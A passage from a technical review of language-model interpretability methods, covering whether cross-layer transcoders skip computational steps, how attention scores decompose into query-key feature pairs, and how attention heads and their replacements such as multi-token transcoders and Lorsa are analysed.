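| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A CLT and a pair of per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs with 32 features per layer, both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder learned what the second layer does. It reads only e, f, g and h, and is active only when the whole expression is true.

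With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight each detect one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. Their first decoders write the intermediate values, and their second decoders write the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that would otherwise be wrong.

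The CLT therefore represents the answer as coming directly from the inputs, but in the network the answer depends on the intermediate results. Cutting the connection from the first layer to the second destroys the answer. CLTs were meant to simplify cases where layers work in parallel, and these two layers work one after the other.

### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

A CLT pays for active features, and a feature that is already active can write to another layer very cheaply. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature costs

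λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

where a is its activation and ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Take λ = c = a = 1 and decoder vectors of length 1:

- One feature with one decoder costs tanh(1) = 0.76.
- One feature with two decoders costs tanh(√2) = 0.89.
- Two features with one decoder each cost 1.52.

The second decoder adds 0.13 to the sparsity penalty, while a second feature adds 0.76. The extra decoder adds less because the length of the joined vectors grows only with the square root of their number, and because the tanh flattens out, so a penalty that is already high can hardly rise further. TopK counts only active features, so extra decoders don't add to the count.

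Training can also discourage a CLT from skipping steps, because a shallow network can approximate a deep one but often needs far more units. A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for much of what a language model computes. The toy network therefore proves that CLTs can skip steps and shows why training may encourage it, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

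### Evidence from language models

If CLTs move work into early features, more features should be active in early layers than in late ones. The researchers trained a CLT and, for comparison, a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with the same settings and all layers trained jointly in both cases. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so the imbalance doesn't come from the activations.

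In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. The cumulative contribution grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is less controlled because it used existing transcoders from different teams.

Neither result proves that the CLTs are skipping steps. If a network computes a feature early and then only maintains or amplifies it, a faithful CLT should also represent it once, in an early layer.

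Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders show two groups of late features behind this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group was also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, so it isn't specific to the licence. Steering against these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

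The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group in the CLT. Its graph connects the "sell" features almost directly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model has memorised the phrase outright. The per-layer graph suggests that ordinary grammar accounts for much of the model's prediction and memorisation adds a correction. The two explanations imply different behaviour on a slightly altered licence.

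The steering results favour the per-layer account, since the verb features clearly affect the prediction, but it isn't certain that this account is right. Any dictionary misses some features, and a single missing group could be an accident of training.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of the problem in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured the share of its decoder's squared length that goes to later layers, and how closely its encoder matches a neuron in the layer where it reads. The correlation between the two was negative in every layer they report, from −0.59 to −0.93. Features unlike any neuron usually had over 80 percent of their decoder in later layers.

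They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers really build together should also differ from any single neuron, so CLTs should produce much the same correlation even when they use cross-layer connections legitimately.

A decoder that writes to many layers is also weak evidence that those layers compute a feature together. *fmxcoders* examined crosscoders, which can read from several layers as well as write to them. The crosscoders' decoders were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers effectively determined whether a typical feature was active.

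### Why interventions can miss a skipped step

Researchers usually check a graph by changing a feature and seeing whether the model responds as predicted. For CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's contributions over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at the new values. This avoids counting the same effect twice, but it weakens the test because the MLPs in that range can't respond to the change.

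In the XOR network, suppressing a lookup feature in both layers would remove the final answer, as the CLT predicts. The experiment would appear to succeed even though the intervention prevented the second neuron from responding. Ameisen and colleagues note that such experiments confirm direct connections almost automatically. The effects further downstream are the informative part of the result.

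Removing single features is often uninformative too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most CLT features had no effect when removed alone, which it attributes to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect.

A more revealing test is to perturb the original model and the replacement in the same way and compare the resulting changes in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues did this with attention held fixed. The changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but agreed much less over further layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, so CLTs don't seem much less faithful on average, although the average could easily hide individual skipped steps.

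### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

One objection to the XOR example is that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, so the researchers should have tested values other than 1 and −1. They replied that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but that this isn't enough to make it faithful. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

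The XOR function itself can illustrate this. The following formula also works as a lookup table, with one term for each combination that makes the expression true:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

It gives the same answer as the network for the 16 original inputs and for every other input between −1 and 1. The two differ only further out. At a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, for example, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. (The trained CLT is a different lookup table, and may fail sooner.)

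An intervention can distinguish the network from the formula without any unusual input. Forcing e and g to zero in the first row of the table above changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, while the formula still gives 1 because it never uses e or g. The steps therefore matter in practice to anyone who wants to know what happens when they remove or edit part of a model. The objection is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs on familiar kinds of text.

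### Changing the penalty

The most direct remedy would be to sum the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. Two decoders of length 1 would then count as 2 rather than 1.41. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues used this sum in their original crosscoders. They noted that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, but recommended it only where finding layer-specific features is unimportant.

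The change may not be enough. A researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how unevenly active features were spread over the layers, possibly because of the tanh. In the earlier example, a feature with two decoders would now have a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, so the second decoder would add 0.20 instead of 0.13, still far less than the 0.76 that a new feature would add.

Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. But a CLT could still skip steps inside the window, and two layers were enough for this to happen in the XOR network. When Lindsey and colleagues tried limited windows for crosscoders, the loss improved steadily as the window grew, and no narrow window clearly captured most of the benefit.

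The paper with the XOR example also suggests rewarding features whose activity follows that of real neurons, or penalising large differences in L0 between layers. The penalty could force a CLT to create spurious features for a layer that does very little.

### A shared budget, and what the replacement score misses

Recent work on sparsity in CLTs has a different aim. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows each token 360 active features in total across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. It selects features by their activation times the length of their joined decoder vector, so writing to more layers helps a feature get selected.

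Compared with a fixed ten features per layer, this lowered the FVU from 27.6 to 27.1 percent and raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received fewer than one. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the number of active features peaked in the middle of the model. But the third layer also received 13.8, far more than expected from its low error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how easily early layers can write to later ones.

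The replacement score depends only on the replacement model's graph, so the new method's higher score doesn't show that it skips fewer steps. The CLT for the XOR network has no reconstruction error, so no influence would come from error nodes and it would get a perfect score of 1.

The score may even favour shortcuts, because losses to error nodes compound with every step. The figures from Ameisen and colleagues fit this pattern. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives

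0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The path lengths and scores come from different prompts, so this is only a rough check. But it suggests that shorter paths account for most of the CLT's advantage, and the score can't tell whether a path is shorter because the CLT merged repeated features or because it skipped a step.

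To find out, researchers have to stop the later layer in the original network from reading what the earlier one wrote. If the behaviour persists, the layers were working in parallel and one feature is a fair description. If it breaks, the later layer was amplifying the earlier result or computing something new from it. The directions in which the two layers write help to distinguish amplification from new computation. An amplified feature keeps roughly the same direction, while in the XOR network the intermediate results and the final answer have entirely different directions.

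## Attention scores as interactions between pairs of features

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. Explaining that requires explaining the attention score, which depends on two vectors, one at the position that attends (the query side) and one at the position it may attend to (the key side). The score is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Its natural unit is therefore a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, rather than a single direction.

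### Expanding a score

Suppose an SAE describes the residual stream at every position, with ε for its reconstruction error:

x_i = b + Σ_a f_a(i) d_a + ε_i

Putting this into score_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and multiplying out gives

score_ij = Σ_a Σ_c f_a(i) f_c(j) · (d_aᵀ W_QK d_c)

  + Σ_c f_c(j) · (bᵀ W_QK d_c)

  + Σ_a f_a(i) · (d_aᵀ W_QK b)

  + bᵀ W_QK b + terms with ε

Each feature pair in the first line contributes the product of the two features' activations and a fixed number, d_aᵀ W_QK d_c, which measures how strongly the head connects feature a in the query to feature c in the key. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the two vectors whose dot product is this number, W_Q d_a and W_K d_c, for SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They point out that a feature can change which positions a given position attends to, or how much attention it receives,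 without corresponding to any recognisable token.

The second line changes the score of positions where feature c is active by an amount that doesn't depend on the query. Ignoring the rescaling at each layer, the third line and the constant bᵀ W_QK b are the same for every position j, so softmax cancels them. So, apart from the error terms, a query feature can affect where the head attends only by interacting with key features.

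For example, suppose a query feature for "a relative's name comes next" has activation 2, a key feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has activation 3, and their interaction strength is 0.5. With all other terms at zero, the score is

| | Key feature absent | Key feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature absent | 0 | 0 |
| Query feature present | 0 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 |

If the only other position has a score of 0, the head gives this position a weight of 0.95 when both features are present and 0.5 in the other three cases, so neither feature has an effect alone. If the features contributed separately, the bottom right cell would be the sum of the two cells next to it, which is 0, instead of 3. Ablating each feature in turn also counts the score twice, because removing either one lowers it by 3. RelP's half rule corrects the same double counting in gated neurons.

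### Two aunts and a multiple-choice question

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses this expansion to improve Anthropic's attribution graphs. The earlier graphs didn't show which heads carried an edge or why a head attended where it did, and for many prompts the latter was the main thing to explain. The new method lists the terms of a head's attention score by size, called *QK attribution*, and records each head's share of every edge, called its "head loading".

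The features in each pair came from ordinary SAEs trained on the residual stream, with no information about attention. The directions are therefore generic, and only the way of combining them matches the network, because it is bilinear and uses the head's own weights. Without transcoders, attributions through MLPs may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team accepted this limitation because the alternatives it tried accumulated more reconstruction error.

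One test prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The old graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows little more than that the model copied the name. QK attribution showed that the heads attended to the first "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

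To test the second reason, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores, which left the content the heads would copy from "Sally" unchanged. When they removed the features this way, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This test is more specific than deleting a feature from the stream, which would change both the score and the content moved. The effect required changing 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When the attention of the remaining heads was frozen, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads probably compensate when some stop attending.

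Information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" must first reach the "Sally" position. Other heads move it there, and their scores came mostly from interactions between "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why one query-key pair per head may not be enough. At the second "Mary", the query feature "Mary" interacted with the key feature "token after Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" interacted with itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. If the head had combined these features into one query direction and one key direction, the cross terms would have been large too.

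Another prompt asked what year World War II ended and gave 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The old graph again had an edge from the token "B" to the answer "B". The new analysis found heads that attend to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score came from the constant on the query side, so these heads favour correct answers in general. Another part came from query features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due. The team reports confirming the mechanism by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and, in some runs, adding them to option A's or C's. How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains mostly unexplained, because error nodes hide the relevant inputs.

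The clearest example of two features mattering in combination comes from a question about whether a banana is yellow. The features feeding into "yes" and "no" looked similar, but different heads carried them. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

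These are case studies on a few prompts, and they don't establish how much of a typical head's score the readable pairs explain.

### Learning the pairs from attention patterns

An SAE on the residual stream has to describe everything in the stream, including information that a given attention layer ignores. In earlier work, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained features for the attention pattern itself. Their method has two steps:

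1. Train two sparse networks that read the residual stream. One predicts the queries of all heads in a layer and the other predicts the keys. The main objective is the KL divergence between the attention pattern these produce and the true one, plus a sparsity penalty.
2. Multiply the output weights of the two networks to get an interaction strength for every query feature, key feature and head. Then train a mask that removes as many of these interactions as possible while keeping the attention pattern accurate.

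The second step is necessary because a large interaction strength has no effect if the two features never occur in the same text. The same is true of connections between transcoder features, but for attention scores the two features must also occur in the right order.

In each of three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features on each side, there were about 69 million possible interactions. The mask removed more than 99.9 percent of them and left between 25,000 and 51,000. That percentage overstates the method's success, because 80 to 95 percent of the features had stopped activating altogether, and removing their interactions has no effect. Among features still in use, the mask removed 80 to 90 percent of the interactions. Only 144 to 270 query features and 256 to 524 key features remained in use, depending on the layer. Either attention uses a small part of the stream or the training was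 poor, and Wynroe and Sharkey think both may be true.

Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model preserved almost all of its performance, but removing the patterns entirely also did relatively little damage. Recovering a known result was a better test. For two heads that earlier research had linked to names, the strongest pair included a key feature for names. Several query features paired with the same key feature, including one for titles that usually precede a name, so "attends to names" may be several behaviours with different triggers. Many other pairs remained hard to interpret.

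These units match the attention pattern as a function, and they match its bilinear form, but the two networks have their own weights. (He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, go further and replace the heads as well.)

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

The head's own weights also provide pairs, without any training. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition:

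W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The u_k are perpendicular directions on the query side, the v_k are perpendicular directions on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of each pair. The score becomes a sum with one term per pair:

score_ij = Σ_k (u_kᵀ x_i) · σ_k · (v_kᵀ x_j)

A head of width 64 has at most 64 such terms. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that heads in GPT-2 small usually use only a few of them at a time. They ran the model on 256 prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and examined cases where a head put more than half its weight on one token. For each case, they discarded the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. Ordinary text gave similarly small numbers.

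The number of terms varied with what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term, while a head that finds earlier copies of the same token used many. This makes sense because checking whether two tokens are identical involves all their properties. A short list of pairs may not exist for such a head.

Franco and Crovella then traced which earlier heads had written in the selected directions. Removing one head's contribution to another in these directions usually weakened the model's preference for the right name, and doubling the contribution strengthened it. The edits barely changed the residual stream, whose cosine similarity with the unedited version was generally above 0.999. Franco and Crovella compared these edits with edits along other singular vectors of the same head and concluded that most of the traced connections are causal.

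### Competition and distance

All of these expansions explain one score at a time, but attention weights depend on the differences between scores. A token with a score of 3 gets 95 percent of the weight if the only other token scores 0, but 12 percent if the other token scores 5. So a head may attend to one token because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms that lower scores at every position, but have to look for the important ones by hand.

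Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replace the score with *relative attention*, which is the score minus the average score of the other positions. This is still linear, so it can be split over singular vectors and over the components that wrote to the residual stream. But the average can hide a single position with a much higher score. For example, if one of ten positions scores 4, another scores 8 and the rest score 0, the first has a relative attention of 3.1 but gets less than 2 percent of the attention weight.

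ACC++, a successor method described in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), uses the real softmax. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. It estimates every signal's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, then removes the most important signals in turn until the weight falls below a threshold. On the name sentences, this cut the average graph for Gemma 2 2B from 7,086 connections to 215, and the graph for GPT-2 small from 639 to 154. Because the procedure stops at that threshold, the smaller graphs may omit other signals that support the attention.

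Distance is a separate complication. Most current models use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. The score is then

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j

where R_(j−i) is a rotation that depends on how far apart the tokens are. There is now a different QK matrix for every distance. Suppose a query feature and a key feature both point along the first axis of a plane that turns by 0.4 radians per token. Their interaction strength is 1 at distance 0, about 0 at distance 4 and about −1 at distance 8. In a plane that turns by only 0.025 radians per token, it would still be 0.98 at distance 8.

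*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to keep one fixed matrix per head by applying the rotations to the token vectors rather than to the matrix. This works if W_Q and W_K have full rank and are numerically well behaved, as they are in the three models examined. It simplifies the decomposition but doesn't remove the dependence on distance. The same feature now has different coordinates at different positions, so a pair of features that explains a score at one distance may not explain it at another.

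### Do singular vectors mean anything?

A singular value decomposition exists for any matrix, even a random one, so its directions need not correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested when they do correspond to features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend whenever the query contained one feature of a chosen pair and the key contained the other. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one chosen pair, the trained QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, singular vectors lined up with the features in all 20 pairs.

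They also derived the direction to expect for a single pair. If the columns of X are the features that can appear in the query, and x₁ is the chosen one, then

u₁ ∝ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x₁

When features are spread evenly in all directions, u₁ points the same way as x₁. Otherwise it tilts away from directions crowded with other features, because that reduces interference. The singular vector is then a good detector for the feature without being the feature's direction, much as an SAE's encoder differs from its decoder. (The proof gives the head a target with this form, so the toy experiments are the more independent evidence.)

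SAE features in GPT-2 are very unevenly spread. They score between 10 and 55 on the paper's measure of unevenness, but the paper's guarantee of approximate alignment requires a score below 0.5. Even so, in toy experiments with unevenness close to the highest level in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was above 0.75. Features were also still aligned when the toy model used rotary encoding, and the model placed features that should work at any distance in the planes that rotate slowly.

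Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested whether a few terms make up most of a head's relative attention, as they should if singular vectors match features. In Pythia-160M, the number of terms needed fell during training to between one and four for the heads examined. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, a few terms were no longer enough. They needed this control because the rule for discarding terms favours short lists. The control shows that these directions are special for the head's inputs, but not that each one has a single meaning.

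There is a simple way for alignment to fail. Suppose a head connects query feature A to key feature A′ and query feature B to key feature B′, with equal strength. The query features are perpendicular, but the key features have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Singular vectors have to be perpendicular on both sides, so the decomposition returns

(A + B)/√2 paired with A′ + B′, strength 1.26

(A − B)/√2 paired with A′ − B′, strength 0.63

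With the key directions scaled to length one, both pairs mix the two features equally, and would do so even if the overlap were only 0.01. If the strengths differ enough, the mixing becomes slight. The toy experiments with several pairs gave each pair a different target strength, so they tested a favourable case. Parameter decomposition, which can also split query and key matrices, doesn't require its pieces to be perpendicular.

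A head may also have more pairs of features to recognise than it has dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors and the weakest shared the last one, so the head could confuse those weaker pairs with each other.

The most direct evidence about meaning comes from the signals that ACC++ finds. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then checked whether a judge accepted the description more often for such texts than for random ones. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description only has to do better than chance, and the decline across these three models suggests that the share may be lower still in larger ones.

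### Starting from a known feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the question of what a direction means by choosing the meaning first. They collect queries q along with two kinds of key: keys that match the query on some property, such as naming a fruit when the prompt asks for fruits, and keys that don't. Everything else should stay the same on average. They then compute

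ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

and take the singular value decomposition of ΔC. Its left singular vectors span the part of query space that carries the property, and its right singular vectors span the corresponding part of key space. The number of singular values needed to capture 99 percent of ΔC's squared size gives the number of dimensions the property occupies.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate of each vector be the property, +1 or −1 equally often, and let the second always be 1. The average of q kᵀ is

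| Match | No match | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | −1 0 | 2 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 1 | 0 0 |

The second coordinate cancels, and only the property remains.

In small attention heads trained to match two hidden variables, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as both fitted in the head. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in superposition and the estimates were inaccurate.

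The team then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items in a list belonging to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in these five dimensions moved far more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than swapping their coordinates in five random dimensions did. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so these heads also use something else.

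In a second task, the prompt listed which box held each of nine objects, then asked for the box of one object. A model can find the box by the object's place in the order or by the object's identity. Lee and colleagues found a separate subspace for each, with two or three dimensions for order and nine or ten for identity. Swapping the contents of either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order subspace also worked for objects that the team hadn't used to find it.

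A query splits into its order part, its identity part and a remainder, so the score does too. In the example shown, the remainder still makes a visible contribution, which measures what the explanation leaves out. But the method can't identify what the remainder contains, since it finds only properties that someone has thought to test. It may also divide the query in the wrong places, because in the small trained heads the network often split one of the researchers' variables into several independent components.

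## Attention heads and what they move between tokens

The feature pairs in the last section explain one head's attention scores at a time, which assumes that a head is a sensible unit. Heads are separate parts of the architecture, since each has its own weights and softmax, and its output is a separate term in the sum that the layer adds to the residual stream. But so are neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic. Similarly, one head may do several unrelated things, and several heads may share one behaviour while also doing other things. Researchers call this *attention superposition*.

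### What individual heads do

Some heads have one clear role. An *induction head* attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, so if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, the model can predict "Potter" after a second "Harry". He et al. measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributes to this behaviour, and found that one head scored 4.0 while the next highest scored 0.89.

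*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing what a head does on ordinary text. The tool revealed a looser kind of induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one rhyming poem, this head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the two words by sound instead of by token. It then copies the line break, as any induction head would.

Earlier research described another head in the same model as helping to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form three clusters, one for each behaviour, so it is probably polysemantic. It attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986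 but not for later ones, a limit that had not been visible in the attention patterns or the QK attributions.

A third head seems to do many things but may do only one. Researchers knew it as the head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, yet none of its strongest examples are multiple-choice questions. It is also active when the model classifies sentiment or continues a dialogue, with different features each time. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, and the head always copies what it attends to. Luger and colleagues guess that its single role is to find content the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced because they lack a description precise enough to test on new text.

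Most heads are harder to describe than these. He et al. cite an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90 percent of them.

A polysemantic head is less of a problem for later layers than a polysemantic neuron. A neuron writes in a single direction, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only by using other neurons. A head can be polysemantic without any superposition, because it can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and later layers can read each from that head alone.

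### Five behaviours in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, in *Circuits Updates – January 2024*, constructed a case in which superposition does occur. They generated five random attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern A_k and OV matrix W_k, both mostly zeros. The correct output was the sum of what all five behaviours move, passed through a ReLU. They then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce it. The model learned one mixing matrix M with two rows and five columns, and used it to combine both the patterns and the OV matrices:

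head h's pattern = Σ_k M_hk A_k

head h's OV matrix = Σ_k M_hk W_k

Writing m_k for column k of M and X for the token vectors, with one token per row and matrices applied from the right, the two heads together produce

Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A_k X W_l

The terms with k = l are the five correct behaviours. The other terms are interference, in which one behaviour's attention pattern moves another behaviour's information. If the five columns had length one and were evenly spaced around a circle, the interference terms would have strengths of 0.31 for neighbouring columns and −0.81 for the rest.

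The trained model arranged the five behaviours much as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues arranged five features in two dimensions. This generally happened only when the OV matrices were sparse. The formula suggests this is because a sparse OV matrix reads and writes few coordinates, so interference rarely affects anything that matters.

The toy model shows little more than that attention superposition is possible. It received finished attention patterns and could add or subtract them freely, while a real head has to produce its pattern with a single softmax, which never gives negative weights. Luger and colleagues, from the same team at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they suspect attention superposition exists but have no confirmed example in a real language model. The limited evidence comes from attempts to replace heads with other units.

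### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the output of an attention layer, after the heads' outputs have been added together. The SAE ignores the boundaries between heads, but a researcher can recover each head's share afterwards. If e_i is the encoder vector of feature i, and position t attends to positions s, the feature's pre-activation is, up to a constant,

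Σ_h Σ_s A^h_ts · (e_iᵀ W_OV^h x_s)

Each term is the contribution of one head from one earlier token.

These features can distinguish cases that look identical at the level of heads. In GPT-2 small, researchers studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and found some features for a repeated name that first appeared before "and", and others for one that first appeared after it. The features came mainly from a single induction head, whose attention pattern looks like plain induction in both cases. The distinction affected the model's behavior. When researchers changed the names and their positions but preserved their order around "and", about 93 percent of the relevant effect remained. When they replaced only "and" with "alongside", about 43 percent remained.

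In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them moderately useful, but less useful than expected. Many resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The new features also aren't tied to particular heads, since each head's share of a feature changes from prompt to prompt. They are visible only at the position that receives the information.

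Attention outputs are also awkward to train on. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions the outputs really use. They take the singular values σ_k of a large table of activation vectors, divide each by their sum to get shares p_k, and compute the *effective rank*:

exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Effective rank depends on how evenly the singular values are distributed, so three equal values give 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9. Across several families of models, the effective rank of attention outputs was about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' output subspaces overlap. Such overlap is compatible with superposition, but it would also happen if heads wrote similar information.

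If an SAE's features start in random directions, many will therefore point where attention outputs barely vary, and these features may never become active. In an SAE with a million features for Llama 3.1 8B, 87 percent were dead in this sense. Starting the features in the subspace that the outputs use, together with a different optimiser, reduced this to below 1 percent. Low rank and dead features are strongly correlated, but the cause has so far been left open.

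### Multi-token transcoders

An attention-output SAE has the same limitation as any other SAE, because its training never uses the layer's input. A *multi-token transcoder* predicts the layer's output from its input at all positions. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the stream at each source position s and computes feature activations f_i(s), as in a transcoder.
2. Each feature moves its activations to later positions using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, with weights c_ih.
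3. At the destination t, the result scales the feature's decoder vector, and all the features add up.

The value that arrives at the destination is

z_i(t) = Σ_s (Σ_h c_ih A^h_ts) · f_i(s)

The weights c_ih show which heads carry the feature. If the transcoder also has to predict what the MLP adds, it can include a pattern that attends only to the current token, which lets a feature behave like an MLP feature.

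Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features were interpretable, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several of these features often had almost the same mixture.

To test for superposition, the team restricted each feature to a single head. This usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The team counts this as moderate evidence for superposition. Some loss was inevitable, since a feature that can mix heads can also use just one. Mixtures can also subtract one pattern from another, and many features did so, attending positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Such a feature may describe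 the layer's output compactly without the layer computing it as a unit.

The same study gives more direct evidence on whether generic directions are enough. The team trained an encoder purely as an SAE, then learned how to move each of its features through a single head. These features were much harder to interpret than single-head features trained for attention from the start. Their error was somewhat lower when very few features were active, but comparable or substantially higher otherwise. Knowing how information moves therefore seems to help when choosing which directions to use.

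One behaviour may also span several layers. A single SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. But these layers were chosen because they had the clearest induction heads, so they probably overlap more than two random layers would.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace the whole attention layer with a wider one with many simple heads of its own, but the results were messy, and they blamed difficulties with training. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa), a method by He and colleagues, got a version of this idea to work. It trains thousands of small heads to predict an attention layer's output from its input.

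Each Lorsa unit has a one-dimensional OV circuit. It reads a single number from every position, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result in a single direction:

v_s = w_vᵀ x_s

z_t = Σ_s A_ts v_s

output_t = z_t w_o

If a unit puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens with values 5 and 0, then the weighted sum z_t is 4, all of it from the first token. At each position, only the K units with the largest z_t contribute to the output.

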